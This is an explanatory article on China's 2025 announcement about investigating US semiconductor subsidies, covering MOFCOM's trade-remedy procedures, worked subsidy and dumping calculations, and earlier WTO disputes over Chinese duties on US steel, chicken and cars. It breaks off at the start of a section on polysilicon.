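# China's investigation of US semiconductor subsidies

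## What China announced in January 2025

On 16 January 2025, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's trade investigations, answered a question about imported computer chips. Chinese makers of mature-node chips, older-generation parts used in cars, appliances and industrial machines, had reportedly asked for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy investigations of their US competitors. The spokesperson called their concerns reasonable and said the ministry would review the industry's applications and start investigations according to law. Within hours, news organizations reported that China would investigate US semiconductor subsidies, or had already begun to.

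As of December 2026, public records showed no subsidy case on chips since the announcement. MOFCOM opened a formal case against some US chips in September 2025, but it was for alleged dumping, which means selling abroad below normal value.

### The complaint

The fullest English account of the reply is Global Times' *Chinese chip industry has right to file application for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy* (2025). According to the spokesperson, Chinese chipmakers had told the ministry that the Biden administration was giving the US chip industry large subsidies. The chipmakers said this gave American companies an unfair advantage, and that those companies were selling mature-node chips in China at low prices and harming Chinese producers. In *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), from CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, the spokesperson instead stated the harm as a fact ("Such an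 act has damaged the legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese industries), though the difference may come from the translation.

The spokesperson blamed the Biden administration, four days before it left office, but named no US company and gave no import volumes or prices. Bloomberg Law's *China Begins Probe Into US Chip Grants, Alleged Dumping* (2025) linked the complaint to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds chip manufacturing and research, and put the funding at about $39 billion. Song's *China to probe US exports of legacy chips* (2025) put it at up to $280 billion. The larger figure covers the entire CHIPS and Science Act, which mostly authorizes scientific research that has little to do with chip factories.

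Xinhua's *China to investigate U.S. exports of legacy chips* (2025) reported that the China Semiconductor Industry Association and the China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export of Machinery and Electronic Products supported the investigation the same day. Both hoped it would help create a level playing field. The semiconductor association also expressed support for foreign chip companies operating in China, which suggests that it objected to imports rather than to foreign ownership as such.

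### What the ministry promised

The ministry promised less than most headlines suggested. As Global Times worded it, the ministry said that if the industry filed an application, the investigating authority would assess it under Chinese law and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and would open investigations as the law required. On that wording, no investigation had started, and the industry may not yet have filed an application. *China to start probing US exports of 'mature chips'* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, noted that Beijing gave no start date or length for the probe.

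Other outlets, including Chinese state media, were more definite that China would investigate. Wang (2025), in *China to investigate US exports of mature chips at low prices*, wrote for China Daily that the country "will launch probe" in response to the industry's application. The regulatory news service MLex interpreted the statement the same way in *China to launch probe into US exports of mature-process chips, Mofcom says* (2025). Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in its first sentence that the ministry was launching a probe, but a few paragraphs later said the authorities would review applications first. Inside Trade's *China launches subsidy investigation over U.S. legacy chip support* (2025) has a similar inconsistency, since its text describes MOFCOM as reviewing petitions. Bloomberg Law went furthest and described a probe that had already begun.

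Differing translations added to the confusion. The spokesperson described the chipmakers' concerns as "reasonable" according to Global Times, "quite normal" according to Xinhua and "understandable" according to China Daily. Calling the concerns "reasonable" would partly endorse them, while calling them "quite normal" would concede nothing about their merits.

Accounts also differ on whether an application existed on 16 January. China Daily wrote as if one did, as did the market research firm TrendForce in *China to Investigate U.S. Chip Subsidies, Suspected Legacy Chips Dumping* (2025). But TrendForce relied on the Commercial Times, which relied on Global Times, and the Global Times article has the "if". Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Song quoted that day, also treated the matter as open, saying China could feel confident "if it does start such a probe". The earliest chip application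 with a public date came six months later. On 23 July 2025, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025), the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association petitioned for what became the dumping case. Most likely, companies had complained to the ministry by January but had not yet filed the paperwork.

### How a formal case opens

A Chinese trade case formally begins with a dated public notice, and the notice has a fairly fixed content. A routine example is the one in Xinhua's *China launches anti-dumping probe into EU p-Nitrotoluene imports* (2026), about a chemical that goes into dyes and pesticides:

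- Two Chinese producers filed a formal application on 14 September 2026.
- Their preliminary evidence showed import volumes staying high from 2022 to 2025 while prices fell by nearly 60 percent.
- MOFCOM decided that the application met the legal requirements and opened the case on 3 October.
- The ministry expects to finish before 3 October 2027, with a possible extension of six months.

The January statement did not name an applicant, define a product, present evidence, or give a start date or deadline. But when MOFCOM opened its anti-dumping case on US chips in September 2025, it used the standard wording, saying it had received an application, reviewed it and found that it met the criteria.

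MOFCOM can also open some inquiries without an application. It did so on 27 March 2026, when it began an investigation of US trade barriers. This type of inquiry examines a foreign government's measures rather than a product's price. The notice, printed in Huanqiu's *商务部:对美国破坏全球产供链相关做法和措施发起贸易壁垒调查*, cites the articles of Chinese law that give the ministry its authority. It also defines the US measures under investigation, sets a six-month limit that can be extended by up to three months, and gives interested parties 20 days to comment on the opening. Even an inquiry the ministry starts itself therefore creates a formal public record that the January statement did not.

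Opening a case has practical consequences for companies that a spokesperson's answer to a reporter does not. Once a case is open, a foreign exporter can register as an interested party, see the case records and submit comments, as the US Commerce Department's Office of Trade Remedy Compliance explained to American chip companies in *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips*. An exporter that ignores the case risks substantial duties.

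### The chips in question

Mature-node chips, also called legacy chips, are made with older manufacturing processes, usually 28 nanometers and above. Chipmakers call each generation of their process a node and name it after a length in nanometers, or billionths of a meter. That length once matched a physical feature of the transistor. It is now little more than a label, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

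The chips that run AI models are at the other end of the range. They perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, so their designers want as many transistors as possible and use processes labeled 5 nanometers or less. The chip that controls a car window gains almost nothing from having so many transistors. An older factory can make it well and cheaply, often on equipment that the owner paid off years ago, so makers of mature-node chips compete heavily on price.

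Analog chips handle continuous signals such as voltage or sound, while digital chips handle ones and zeros. An analog chip may convert a temperature sensor's reading into numbers for a processor, or hold a battery's output steady. Most are made on mature nodes, because shrinking the transistors does little to improve them and very small transistors cannot withstand high voltages. The terms overlap, but "mature-node" refers to the manufacturing process and "analog" to the chip's function. The January complaint covered mature-node chips generally. The September 2025 case covered only two kinds of analog chip: interface chips, which carry data between parts of a system, and gate drivers, which switch power transistors on and off.

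### Subsidy cases and dumping cases

An anti-subsidy investigation determines whether imports subsidized by a foreign government injure a domestic industry. It can lead to a countervailing duty, an import duty no larger than the subsidy it offsets.

In an anti-dumping investigation, a government examines whether foreign companies are selling a product below its normal value, usually the price in their home market, and thereby injuring a domestic industry. If they are, it can impose an anti-dumping duty of up to the dumping margin, which is the difference between the normal value and the export price, as a percentage of the export price.

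An anti-subsidy case concerns a government's policy, while an anti-dumping case concerns a company's prices. The Chinese chipmakers' complaint combined the two, alleging that subsidies led to low prices and that low prices caused harm. The complaint could lead to either kind of case, but the evidence would differ. A low price does not prove that a subsidy caused it, and a subsidized company may charge the same price at home and abroad, in which case it is not dumping.

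### The week of the announcement

The statement came in the last full week of the Biden administration, which unveiled new rules for AI chip exports on Monday 13 January and added controls on 15 January that required companies to do more checking of their own. Beijing had already objected in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). Three weeks earlier, on 23 December 2024, the US government had opened an inquiry into China's mature-node chips under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate and respond to foreign trade practices it finds unfair. Bloomberg Law described the Chinese announcement as potentially one of Beijing's strongest retaliatory moves against US technology sanctions, while TrendForce reported the suggestion that it was a response to the Section 301 inquiry. The second explanation fits better, because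 the inquiry concerned the same class of chip that the Chinese industry was complaining about, while the export rules concerned advanced chips. Ma, the analyst, linked the two issues because, in his view, US companies had stopped selling China their advanced chips while dumping older ones there. On the day of the announcement, MOFCOM also said that it would, in due course, tighten its own export controls on strategic resources with both civilian and military uses.

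### The date, and what came after

China announced the investigation in January 2025, though some accounts mistakenly date the announcement to October 2026. *China Investigates U.S. Semiconductor Subsidies Over Market Harm* (Ahmad, 2025), the news report whose headline matches those accounts, appeared in Thailand's Chiang Rai Times on 17 January 2025. No Chinese subsidy case on US chips has turned up for October 2026, and the Chinese inquiries known to be open that month into US government measures concerned trade barriers.

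*Foreign Trade Remedy Proceedings Against U.S. Companies*, a list from the US government's Office of Trade Remedy Compliance updated on 25 November 2026, includes no Chinese subsidy case on semiconductors. Its only Chinese subsidy case is a review of duties on n-propanol, an industrial chemical. The absence of a chip case is weak evidence on its own, because the office warns that the list is not comprehensive, and it omits even the 2025 dumping case on analog chips. The list does show that China ended two dumping cases against US goods in October 2026, one on a plastic and one on tubes for CT scanners.

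The main dates from the US inquiry onward are these:

- **23 December 2024:** The United States opened its Section 301 inquiry into Chinese mature-node chips.
- **16 January 2025:** MOFCOM responded to the Chinese chipmakers' complaint.
- **13 September 2025:** MOFCOM opened the anti-dumping case on US analog chips. That month MOFCOM also began an "anti-discrimination" investigation of US measures against China's chip industry.
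- **30 October 2025:** Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan. A White House fact sheet of 1 November, which California Insider quoted, had China terminating its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, dumping cases included.
- **28 November 2025:** MOFCOM closed a consultation in the analog chip case, the last step that Digital Policy Alert's *China* records.
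- **23 December 2025:** The United States concluded its Section 301 inquiry and put off any added tariff on Chinese chips for at least 18 months, according to 华尔街见闻's *The United States has ended the previous government's investigation into chip trade* (2025).
- **27 March 2026:** MOFCOM opened two trade barrier investigations of US measures, one on global supply chains and one on green products.
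- **5 August 2026:** MOFCOM began a national security investigation of imported printing and copying equipment, part of a package of countermeasures against the United States that Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes.
- **30 September 2026:** MOFCOM extended both trade barrier investigations, as reported in Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026).
- **17 November 2026:** MOFCOM threatened countermeasures over new US limits on remote access to advanced chips, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

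## How China decides whether a foreign subsidy has caused harm

Before China can put a countervailing duty on US chips, MOFCOM must establish five things. A US public body must have made a financial contribution to a company, and the company must have benefited from it. The subsidy must be specific, meaning that only certain firms or industries could get it. Chinese producers must have suffered injury, and the subsidized imports must have caused it.

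These tests come from the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement), which binds both China and the United States. China's Countervailing Regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) adopted in 2001, follow the agreement closely and add a procedure. The English text in the WTO's *Notification of Laws and Regulations under Article 32.6 of the Agreement* (2002) divides the work between two agencies that no longer exist. The *Decision of the State Council on Amendments to the Anti-subsidy Regulations* (2004) replaced the trade agency with MOFCOM, and under the amended *Anti-Subsidy Regulations of the People's Republic of China (revised in 2004)* MOFCOM decides both whether a subsidy exists and whether it caused injury. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides the first question and the International Trade Commission decides the second. MOFCOM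 also handles China's trade negotiations, so it would both judge a case against US chips and negotiate with Washington.

A government can respond to a foreign subsidy with a countervailing duty, which leaves the subsidy in place and offsets it at the border. It can also bring a dispute at the WTO, which may recommend that the other country withdraw the subsidy, as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry explains in its 2025 survey of trade rules.

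### Who may petition

Any domestic industry, or any person or organization acting for it, may petition in writing. The petition must describe the imported product, name the known exporters, give the volume and value of Chinese production, and include evidence of the subsidy, the injury and the causal link between them.

The petition also needs enough support, which MOFCOM measures by output rather than by number of companies. Supporters must produce more than 50 percent of the output of producers that take a side, and at least 25 percent of the country's total output of the product. Suppose that companies with 40 percent of Chinese output support a petition, companies with 20 percent oppose it, and the rest stay silent. The petition passes because the supporters have two-thirds of the output that took a side and 40 percent of the total. If the supporters had only 20 percent of Chinese output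 and the opponents had 5 percent, the petition would pass the first test but fail the second.

The China Semiconductor Industry Association's statement of support in January 2025 could not meet these tests by itself. An association may file on the industry's behalf, but MOFCOM still has to count the output of the producers that support the petition. MOFCOM may leave out producers that have ties to the exporters or that import the product themselves. The count also depends on how the petition defines the product. "Mature-node chips" covers thousands of parts that cannot replace one another, and a petition on all of them would need support from much of the Chinese chip industry, far more companies than a petition on one or two kinds of chip would need.

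In special circumstances, MOFCOM can open a subsidy case without a petition if it has sufficient evidence of the subsidy, the injury and a causal link between them. The lack of a petition in January 2025 therefore did not by itself rule out a case.

### From petition to duty

MOFCOM has 60 days to examine a petition, or longer in special circumstances. Before it opens a case, it must invite the exporting country's government to consultations about the subsidy. The invitation gives that government early warning and a chance to dispute the claims, but the government can't block the case.

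China's recent case on European Union dairy products shows the whole sequence. The dates below come from MOFCOM's final ruling and the announcement that Huanqiu published with it.

| Step | Rule | EU dairy case |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Must meet the 50 and 25 percent tests | 29 July 2024 |
| Consultations | Invitation before opening | 14 August 2024 |
| Opening | Within 60 days of the petition, extendable | 21 August 2024 |
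| Preliminary finding | No fixed date | 22 December 2025 |
| Deposits | Not in the first 60 days; four months at most | From 23 December 2025 |
| Final finding | Within 12 months of opening, or 18 if extended | 12 February 2026 |
| Duty | Five years, renewable | From 13 February 2026 |

After opening the case, MOFCOM asked interested companies to register. Dozens did, too many to examine individually, so the ministry chose a sample of three, including the Dutch dairy group FrieslandCampina, based on export volume, product mix and location. It then sent questionnaires to the EU, the exporters, and Chinese producers and importers. It held a hearing in March 2025 and checked the answers on site, first at three Chinese dairy companies and later at the European Commission, four national governments and the sampled exporters.

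The scope of a case can also grow after it opens. In November 2024 the Chinese dairy associations asked MOFCOM to investigate more subsidy programs, and the ministry held a second round of consultations with the EU and sent more questionnaires.

After a preliminary finding against the imports, China can require importers to pay a cash deposit or post a bond at the preliminary rate while the case continues. If the final duty is lower, they get the difference back, and if it is higher, they do not owe the extra. MOFCOM proposes provisional and final duties, the State Council Tariff Commission decides on them, and customs collects them.

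A case can also end in an undertaking, in which the foreign government promises to remove or limit the subsidy, or an exporter promises to raise its prices. Several European dairy companies offered price undertakings. The Chinese associations objected that the products came in too many varieties for anyone to enforce a minimum price, and MOFCOM concluded that the offers did not meet the legal requirements. The same objection would apply to chips, since a large analog chipmaker sells tens of thousands of different parts.

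A duty lasts five years unless a review finds that subsidies and injury would probably continue or return without it. Renewals can keep a duty in place for more than a decade. China imposed duties of 7.5 to 12.4 percent on potato starch from the EU in September 2011, according to MOFCOM's later review of those duties, and renewed them for five years in 2017. The Chinese starch industry asked for another review in July 2022, and MOFCOM opened one that September, as the renewal was running out. Companies that object to a final finding or a duty can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue in a Chinese court.

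### What happens to those who do not answer

If a company or government withholds necessary information, misses a reasonable deadline or seriously obstructs the investigation, MOFCOM may base its decision on "the facts available". The SCM Agreement has the same rule. The rule prevents an exporter from defeating a case by staying silent, but it also gives the investigator wide discretion over which facts to use in place of the missing information.

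The dairy case depended partly on this rule. The EU pays farmers a basic income subsidy according to the land they hold, whatever they produce. MOFCOM asked for lists of recipients and amounts to find out how much of the subsidy went to dairy farms. It considered the EU's answers incomplete, sent a second questionnaire, and during its visits asked to see the EU's payment records and a French database. Officials refused, saying one system was internal and they had no authorization for the other. The EU argued that the information on its roughly six million farm beneficiaries was already public and that a printed list of farmers would have been worthless.

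MOFCOM then used partial figures from two countries to represent all 27 EU members. Dairy farmers received more than 11.3 percent of the subsidy in Italy and made up more than 13 percent of the recipients in France. Because EU law divides farm products into 24 sectors, the ministry reasoned that dairy was getting a disproportionate share.

This reasoning is weak. An equal split among 24 sectors would give each about 4 percent, but the sectors differ greatly in size, and dairy is one of the largest in European farming. A fair test would compare dairy's share of the money with its share of farmland or output. The French figure counts farmers rather than money. Still, the EU had given MOFCOM little other information to use, and the rule puts the burden of missing information on the side that failed to provide it.

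In a subsidy case on chips, MOFCOM would send questionnaires to the US government and might ask to inspect its records of awards to chip companies. The regulations allow Washington to object to an inspection, but MOFCOM could then base its finding on whatever the petitioners had supplied.

Companies that do not take part in an investigation also lose influence over the result. MOFCOM refused to consider comments from one cheese company, Grozette, because it had not taken part and had supplied no evidence. The ministry was also strict about deadlines and company names. It turned down an EU request for a second hearing, which arrived two days after the deadline. It ruled that a Spanish company's goods would be charged the general EU rate, instead of the rate for companies that cooperated, if importers declared them under "INNOLACT, SL" rather than "INNOLACT S.L."

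### Proving that a subsidy exists

Under Article 1 of the *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a financial contribution can be a cash grant, a loan, a purchase of shares, a loan guarantee, or revenue that a government gives up, for instance through tax credits. It can also be goods or services that a government provides, which could include cheap land for one factory but not general infrastructure such as a public road to an industrial district. China's regulations have the same list.

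The benefit is what the company gained compared with ordinary market terms. China's regulations prescribe a calculation for each form of aid:

- For a grant, the benefit is the whole amount.
- For a loan, it is the interest the company saved compared with a normal commercial loan. For a loan guarantee, it is the interest saved compared with borrowing without the guarantee.
- For goods or services from the government, it is the discount from the market price. For goods the government buys, it is the amount paid above the market price.
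- For tax relief, it is the difference between the tax due and the tax paid.
- For a purchase of shares, it is all the capital the company received.

The last Chinese rule is harsh because, read literally, it would count the full price of shares as a subsidy even when the government pays the market price and gets something of equal value in return. Under Article 14 of the SCM Agreement, a government share purchase confers a benefit only if it departs from the usual practice of private investors. The difference could matter for chip companies in which the US government has taken a stake.

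A subsidy is specific if a law or government decision limits it to certain enterprises or industries, or to businesses in a designated area. A low corporate tax rate that applies to every company is not specific. Export subsidies, and subsidies that require a company to use domestic rather than imported goods, are automatically specific.

The dairy ruling illustrates both of the usual ways to prove specificity. One EU program pays farmers for producing particular goods, which EU rules limited to 21 farm products at first and later to 19. The EU argued that any farm that met the conditions could apply. MOFCOM answered that a farm growing anything outside the list could not, which seems right. The land-based subsidy had no such list, so MOFCOM had to rely on how the money was distributed, with the weak result described above.

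For chips, specificity would probably be the easiest element to prove. The CHIPS Act names the industry in both its funding and its tax credit for chip factories. Specificity could be harder to prove for state and local aid, because many US states offer the same tax reductions to any large employer.

### Calculating the subsidy rate

MOFCOM expresses the subsidy as a percentage of sales:

**subsidy rate = benefit assigned to the period ÷ sales it supports**

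The investigation period is usually a recent year, such as April 2023 to March 2024 in the dairy case. Investigators count tax relief in the year the company receives it, but they spread a grant for a factory over several years because it helps the company for as long as the factory runs. MOFCOM spread one-time subsidies to dairy companies over ten years, so it looked at aid from the investigation period and the nine years before it.

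A hypothetical US company that makes mature-node chips receives a $1 billion grant to build a factory and a $1 billion government loan at 3 percent interest when banks are charging 5 percent. It also pays $50 million in tax when it would normally owe $80 million.

| Aid | Calculation | Benefit for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1 billion ÷ 10 years | $100 million |
| Loan | $1 billion × (5% − 3%) | $20 million |
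| Tax relief | $80 million − $50 million | $30 million |
| Total | | $150 million |

If the aid supports $5 billion of chip sales a year, the subsidy rate is $150 million ÷ $5 billion, or 3 percent. China could then charge a duty of up to 3 percent on this company's chips, which comes to $30,000 on a shipment worth $1 million. (The example spreads the grant evenly and ignores interest on the part not yet used up, which some investigators add.)

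Both the SCM Agreement and China's regulations require an investigator to end a case if the subsidy is below 1 percent of the product's value. The Chinese threshold is 2 percent for goods from developing countries. Suppose the invented company has total sales of $20 billion, and the aid supports all of its business rather than one line of chips. The same $150 million is then 0.75 percent of sales, so the case against the company ends without a duty.

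The investigator's choices can therefore decide the outcome. If MOFCOM spread the grant over five years instead of ten, the yearly benefit would rise to $250 million. The rate on $20 billion of sales would then be 1.25 percent, high enough for the case to continue. If MOFCOM counted the whole grant in one year against the $5 billion of chip sales, the rate would be 21 percent, but that method would be hard to defend for a factory that will run for decades.

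The subsidy calculation also depends on which products the money helped. In the dairy case, MOFCOM divided each program's benefit across the range of products that received it. If our company's grant had paid for a factory that makes only advanced chips, MOFCOM should exclude the grant from a case on mature-node chips. The remaining $50 million would be exactly 1 percent of the $5 billion in sales, just enough to keep the case from being terminated.

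The exporters in the dairy case were companies that make cheese and cream, but the EU pays its subsidies to farmers. The EU argued that the dairy industry could not receive the money. A similar argument could arise over chips, because many companies design chips but pay another company to manufacture them. If the manufacturer gets the grant, an investigator has to show how much of it reaches the designer through lower prices.

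### Proving injury and its cause

Injury can mean material harm to an existing industry, a threat of such harm, or a serious delay in establishing a new industry. The third form could be useful to China for types of chip that Chinese companies have barely begun to make. The regulations require a finding of threat to be based on facts, not on "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".

The investigator compares the imports with the "like product", meaning the identical domestic product or, if there is none, one that closely resembles the imports. It examines whether the imports have grown, either in absolute terms or relative to Chinese production or consumption. It also examines whether they have undercut domestic prices, pushed those prices down, or prevented increases that would otherwise have happened. It then examines the condition of the domestic industry, including its output,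 sales, profits, market share and employment. This part of the inquiry covers a longer period than the part on the subsidy, because one bad year is weak evidence of harm. In the dairy case, it covered more than four years, compared with one year for the subsidy.

Losses in the Chinese industry do not prove that a subsidy caused harm, since the regulations forbid MOFCOM to attribute harm from other causes to the subsidy. Article 15 of the SCM Agreement lists examples of other causes, including falling demand, changes in technology, competition between foreign and domestic producers, and unsubsidized imports. Suppose that US chips hold a steady 10 percent of the Chinese market while Chinese producers double their capacity and prices fall by a third. The Chinese producers have suffered, but their own expansion explains the fall in prices better than the imports do. Neither the agreement nor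 the Chinese regulations prescribe a method for separating the causes, so the finding depends heavily on how thoroughly MOFCOM separates them.

MOFCOM can find that subsidized imports caused injury even if the subsidy accounts for only part of the difference in price. Suppose a US chip sells in China for $0.80, the Chinese equivalent sells for $1.00, and the subsidy rate is 3 percent. MOFCOM could still find injury, but the duty may not exceed the subsidy, so it would raise the price of the US chip only to about $0.82 and give Chinese producers very little protection.

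### How the revised Foreign Trade Law affects a case

In December 2025, China revised its Foreign Trade Law, which ranks above the Countervailing Regulations, with effect from 1 March 2026. The revision did not change the tests for a subsidy case. Wei (2025) compared the old and new texts and found that the article on subsidies has the same wording and was only renumbered, from 42 to 47. The wording of the article on dumping is also unchanged.

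The revision does not change the detailed steps, because the support tests, consultations and time limits are in the regulations. However, officials must now protect personal information and internal government information as well as state and business secrets. The law also now expressly allows the government to adjust a duty if exporters try to evade it.

The larger changes give China more ways to act without a subsidy case. Article 53 in the official text of the revised law lets MOFCOM assess another country's trade policies whenever it sees a need. Covington's *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares this power to the US Section 301 process. Article 51 lets China take countermeasures when another country breaks a trade agreement and the agreement's dispute settlement system has stopped working. The WTO's system at least partly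 fits that description, because its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. Neither power requires MOFCOM to calculate a subsidy rate or prove injury, so China could prefer them to a countervailing case when it wants to pressure Washington.

### How a dumping case differs

Dumping cases have the same tests for injury and causation as subsidy cases, and the same time limit of 12 to 18 months. But under the State Council's *Anti-dumping Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2005), MOFCOM must find dumping instead of a subsidy, so it does not need to find any government action. It does not have to consult the US government before opening the case, trace public money or show that aid was specific. The main evidence is the exporter's record of prices and costs.

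Suppose a US company sells a chip for $1.00 at home and $0.80 in China. The $0.20 difference is 25 percent of the export price, so the dumping margin is 25 percent. A 25 percent duty would raise the Chinese price to $1.00. In the subsidy example, the duty on the same $0.80 chip was less than three cents. Dumping duties depend on the price difference, which can be large even when a subsidy is small or absent, but they are not always higher than subsidy duties.

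A company that charges the same low price everywhere can still be found to be dumping. The Office of Trade Remedy Compliance describes dumping as selling below "prices or costs", because an investigator can set aside home sales made at a loss and construct a normal value from the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. If a chip sells for $0.80 both at home and abroad but the constructed value is $0.90, the dumping margin is 12.5 percent. The minimum margin is 2 percent in a dumping case, compared with 1 percent for a subsidy.

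The two kinds of case also expose companies to different risks. In a dumping case, an exporter can largely control whether MOFCOM has to rely on other facts by providing its own records. In a subsidy case, the government holds much of the evidence, so a company that answers every question can still suffer if its government does not. A dumping petition is also simpler for the Chinese side to prepare, since it requires evidence on prices but not on US public spending. That may be one reason the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association's petition of July 2025 led to a dumping case, even though the complaint that January had been mainly about subsidies.

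## Earlier Chinese cases against US subsidies

China first used its countervailing duty law against American electrical steel, imposing duties in April 2010. Duties on US chicken, large cars and solar-grade polysilicon followed within four years. The United States challenged the steel, chicken and car duties at the WTO and won most of its claims in each case. But the steel and car duties expired before the last rulings on them, and the chicken duties lasted more than seven years.

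| Product | Duties in force | Subsidy duty | Dumping duty | WTO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical steel | April 2010 to April 2015 | 11.7–12%; others 44.6% | 7.8–19.9%; others 64.8% | China mostly lost in 2012 and partly in 2015 |
| Chicken | August 2010 to February 2018 | 4.0–12.5%; others 30.3% | 50.3–53.4%; others 105.4% | China mostly lost in 2013 and 2018 |
| Large cars | December 2011 to December 2013 | 6.2–12.9% | 2.0–21.5% | China mostly lost in 2014 |
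| Solar-grade polysilicon | Since January 2014 | 0–2.1% | 53.3–57% | No US challenge |

"Others" are companies that did not register for the investigation. MOFCOM investigated both dumping and subsidies in all four cases, and importers paid duties for both. Importers of chicken from Tyson Foods paid 12.5 percent for subsidies in addition to 50.3 percent for dumping.

### Electrical steel

Grain-oriented electrical steel is used in the cores of power transformers. In 2009 two Chinese producers, Wuhan Iron and Steel and Baosteel, complained that 27 US federal and state laws subsidized their American competitors. MOFCOM based its duties on far fewer laws, namely the "Buy America" provisions of the 2009 US stimulus law and state procurement laws, according to the WTO case summary in antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS414* (2013). It reasoned that these laws kept foreign steelmakers out of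 the bidding, so public buyers paid American mills above-market prices.

The US challenge, dispute DS414, went to a WTO panel and then, on appeal, to the Appellate Body. The panel examined 11 of the programs MOFCOM had investigated and found that MOFCOM had lacked sufficient evidence to open a case on any of them. *China – Countervailing and Anti-dumping Duties* (Prusa and Vermulst 2014) describes some of the weaker cases. According to the US government, a 1981 tax law on the list had stopped operating 27 years before the period under investigation. A Medicare subsidy for retirees' prescription drugs was open to any employer with a qualifying health plan, so it was not specific to steel. The panel required some evidence of every element of a subsidy for every program. The ruling had little effect on the duties, because MOFCOM had concluded that none of the 11 programs counted.

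MOFCOM's more important finding was that American steel had pushed down Chinese prices because it was cheap and arriving in growing quantities. According to the Appellate Body's 2012 report, the volume of imports under investigation rose 61 percent in 2008 and was up 24 percent in the first quarter of 2009 from a year earlier. But import prices also rose, by 3 percent in 2007 and 18 percent in 2008. They fell 1.25 percent in early 2009, when the imports cost more than Chinese steel.

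To show that the imports had been cheap before then, MOFCOM compared average unit values, which are the value of a year's sales divided by the quantity. These averages depend on the mix of grades sold as well as on prices. Suppose two mills both charge $2,000 a ton for basic steel and $3,000 for the better grade. If one sells 80 percent basic steel and the other sells 80 percent of the better grade, their averages are $2,200 and $2,800, so the first looks much cheaper even though both charge the same prices. MOFCOM did not adjust for grade, or for the possibility that importers were selling to traders while Chinese mills sold to final users.

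China replied that 97 percent of the imports fell under a single tariff heading, so a breakdown would have changed nothing, and that the American companies had not objected at the time. The Appellate Body did not review the first point, which China had raised under the wrong claim. It answered the second by holding that an investigator must make sure prices are comparable whether or not anyone objects. The growth in imports was not enough to support the finding either, because MOFCOM had never explained whether volume alone would have pushed prices down.

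MOFCOM also lost on causation and disclosure. Chinese steelmakers had been adding capacity rapidly, and the panel found that MOFCOM was wrong to rule this out as a contributing cause of their losses. MOFCOM also told the American companies that their prices were low without disclosing the price comparisons behind that statement, so they could not contest it.

MOFCOM set the 44.6 percent subsidy rate for any American producers that had not registered and that it did not know about. The panel ruled that MOFCOM had no proper basis for using "facts available" against them. The rate affected no company in practice because, as Prusa and Vermulst point out, the only two US producers, AK Steel and ATI, had both cooperated.

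China won several points. The panel accepted that MOFCOM could use facts available for part of the subsidy calculation for AK Steel and ATI, but it did not accept MOFCOM's assumption that they had made 100 percent use of the procurement programs. It also found that MOFCOM did not have to publish the confidential calculations behind the dumping margins. The panel rejected the US complaint that MOFCOM had not properly explained why closed bidding produced prices above the market, but only because the rule in question covers what a notice must contain, not whether the reasoning is sound. On appeal, China established that an exporter's policy of undercutting can depress prices even if its goods never end up cheaper, because local producers may cut their prices first.

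China had until 31 July 2013 to comply, and that day MOFCOM issued a new decision that kept the duties at adjusted rates. MOFCOM no longer claimed that American steel was cheaper, and relied instead on rising imports and the Chinese mills' loss of market share. In July 2015 a second panel faulted this decision too, because MOFCOM had not compared the price figures it had and had ignored the effect of steel from other countries. The duties had expired three months earlier. Qin and Vandenbussche (2016), in *China–GOES (Article 21.5)*, call part of the panel's reasoning circular and would require investigators to model what prices would have been without the imports. They also note that by this stage nobody disputed that the steel was subsidized, so the argument was entirely about harm.

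### Chicken and cars

In the chicken case, dispute DS427, MOFCOM argued that US support for corn and soybean growers benefited chicken producers by making feed cheaper. In 2013 the panel ruled against China on most issues, including the price analysis and the rate for companies that had not registered. Prusa and Vermulst describe some of the basic procedural failures in a second 2014 article, *China – Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duty Measures on Broiler Products from the United States*. The US government had asked for a hearing with the Chinese producers present, but MOFCOM offered a meeting with its own officials instead. China later said that MOFCOM had telephoned the other parties and that none wanted to attend, but it had no record of the calls. MOFCOM had also let the Chinese industry black out figures on output, stocks and wages in its petition without summarizing them well enough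 for the Americans to respond.

The dumping side of the case raised the question of how to divide shared costs among the products of one chicken. American producers assigned most of the cost to breast meat and almost none to the feet, which have little value in the United States but sell well in China and were the main US chicken export there. If the feet are assigned almost no cost, they can hardly be dumped, but if they are assigned a share based on weight, the dumping margin can be large. The panel decided most of this on procedural grounds and left open how the costs should be divided. A chip factory that runs many designs on the same equipment also has to divide shared costs, and the method could decide the result of a chip dumping case too.

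The United States told the WTO that its chicken exports to China had fallen by nearly 90 percent under the duties, according to Fox Business' *WTO backs complaint against Chinese duties on U.S. chicken exports*. China kept the duties after the 2013 ruling and removed them in February 2018, a month after a second panel also found against it.

The car case, DS440, concerned China's duties on American-made cars and SUVs with engines of 2.5 liters or more. The subsidy at issue was the US government's rescue of General Motors and Chrysler during the financial crisis. *US Wins Trade Enforcement Case Against China On Autos*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, said the US had won nearly all its claims, while Xinhua's report in China Daily, *WTO circulates report on US complaint over Chinese auto duties* (2014), stressed that the panel had rejected some of them. Both accounts are accurate,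 but China had let the duties lapse five months before the US victory. Mitchell and Prusa's *China–Autos Haven't We Danced This Dance Before* (2016) argues that the WTO can hardly discourage this kind of protection, because its remedies apply only to the future. A country that loses has to change its duties, but it does not have to compensate exporters for duties they have already paid.

### Polysilicon

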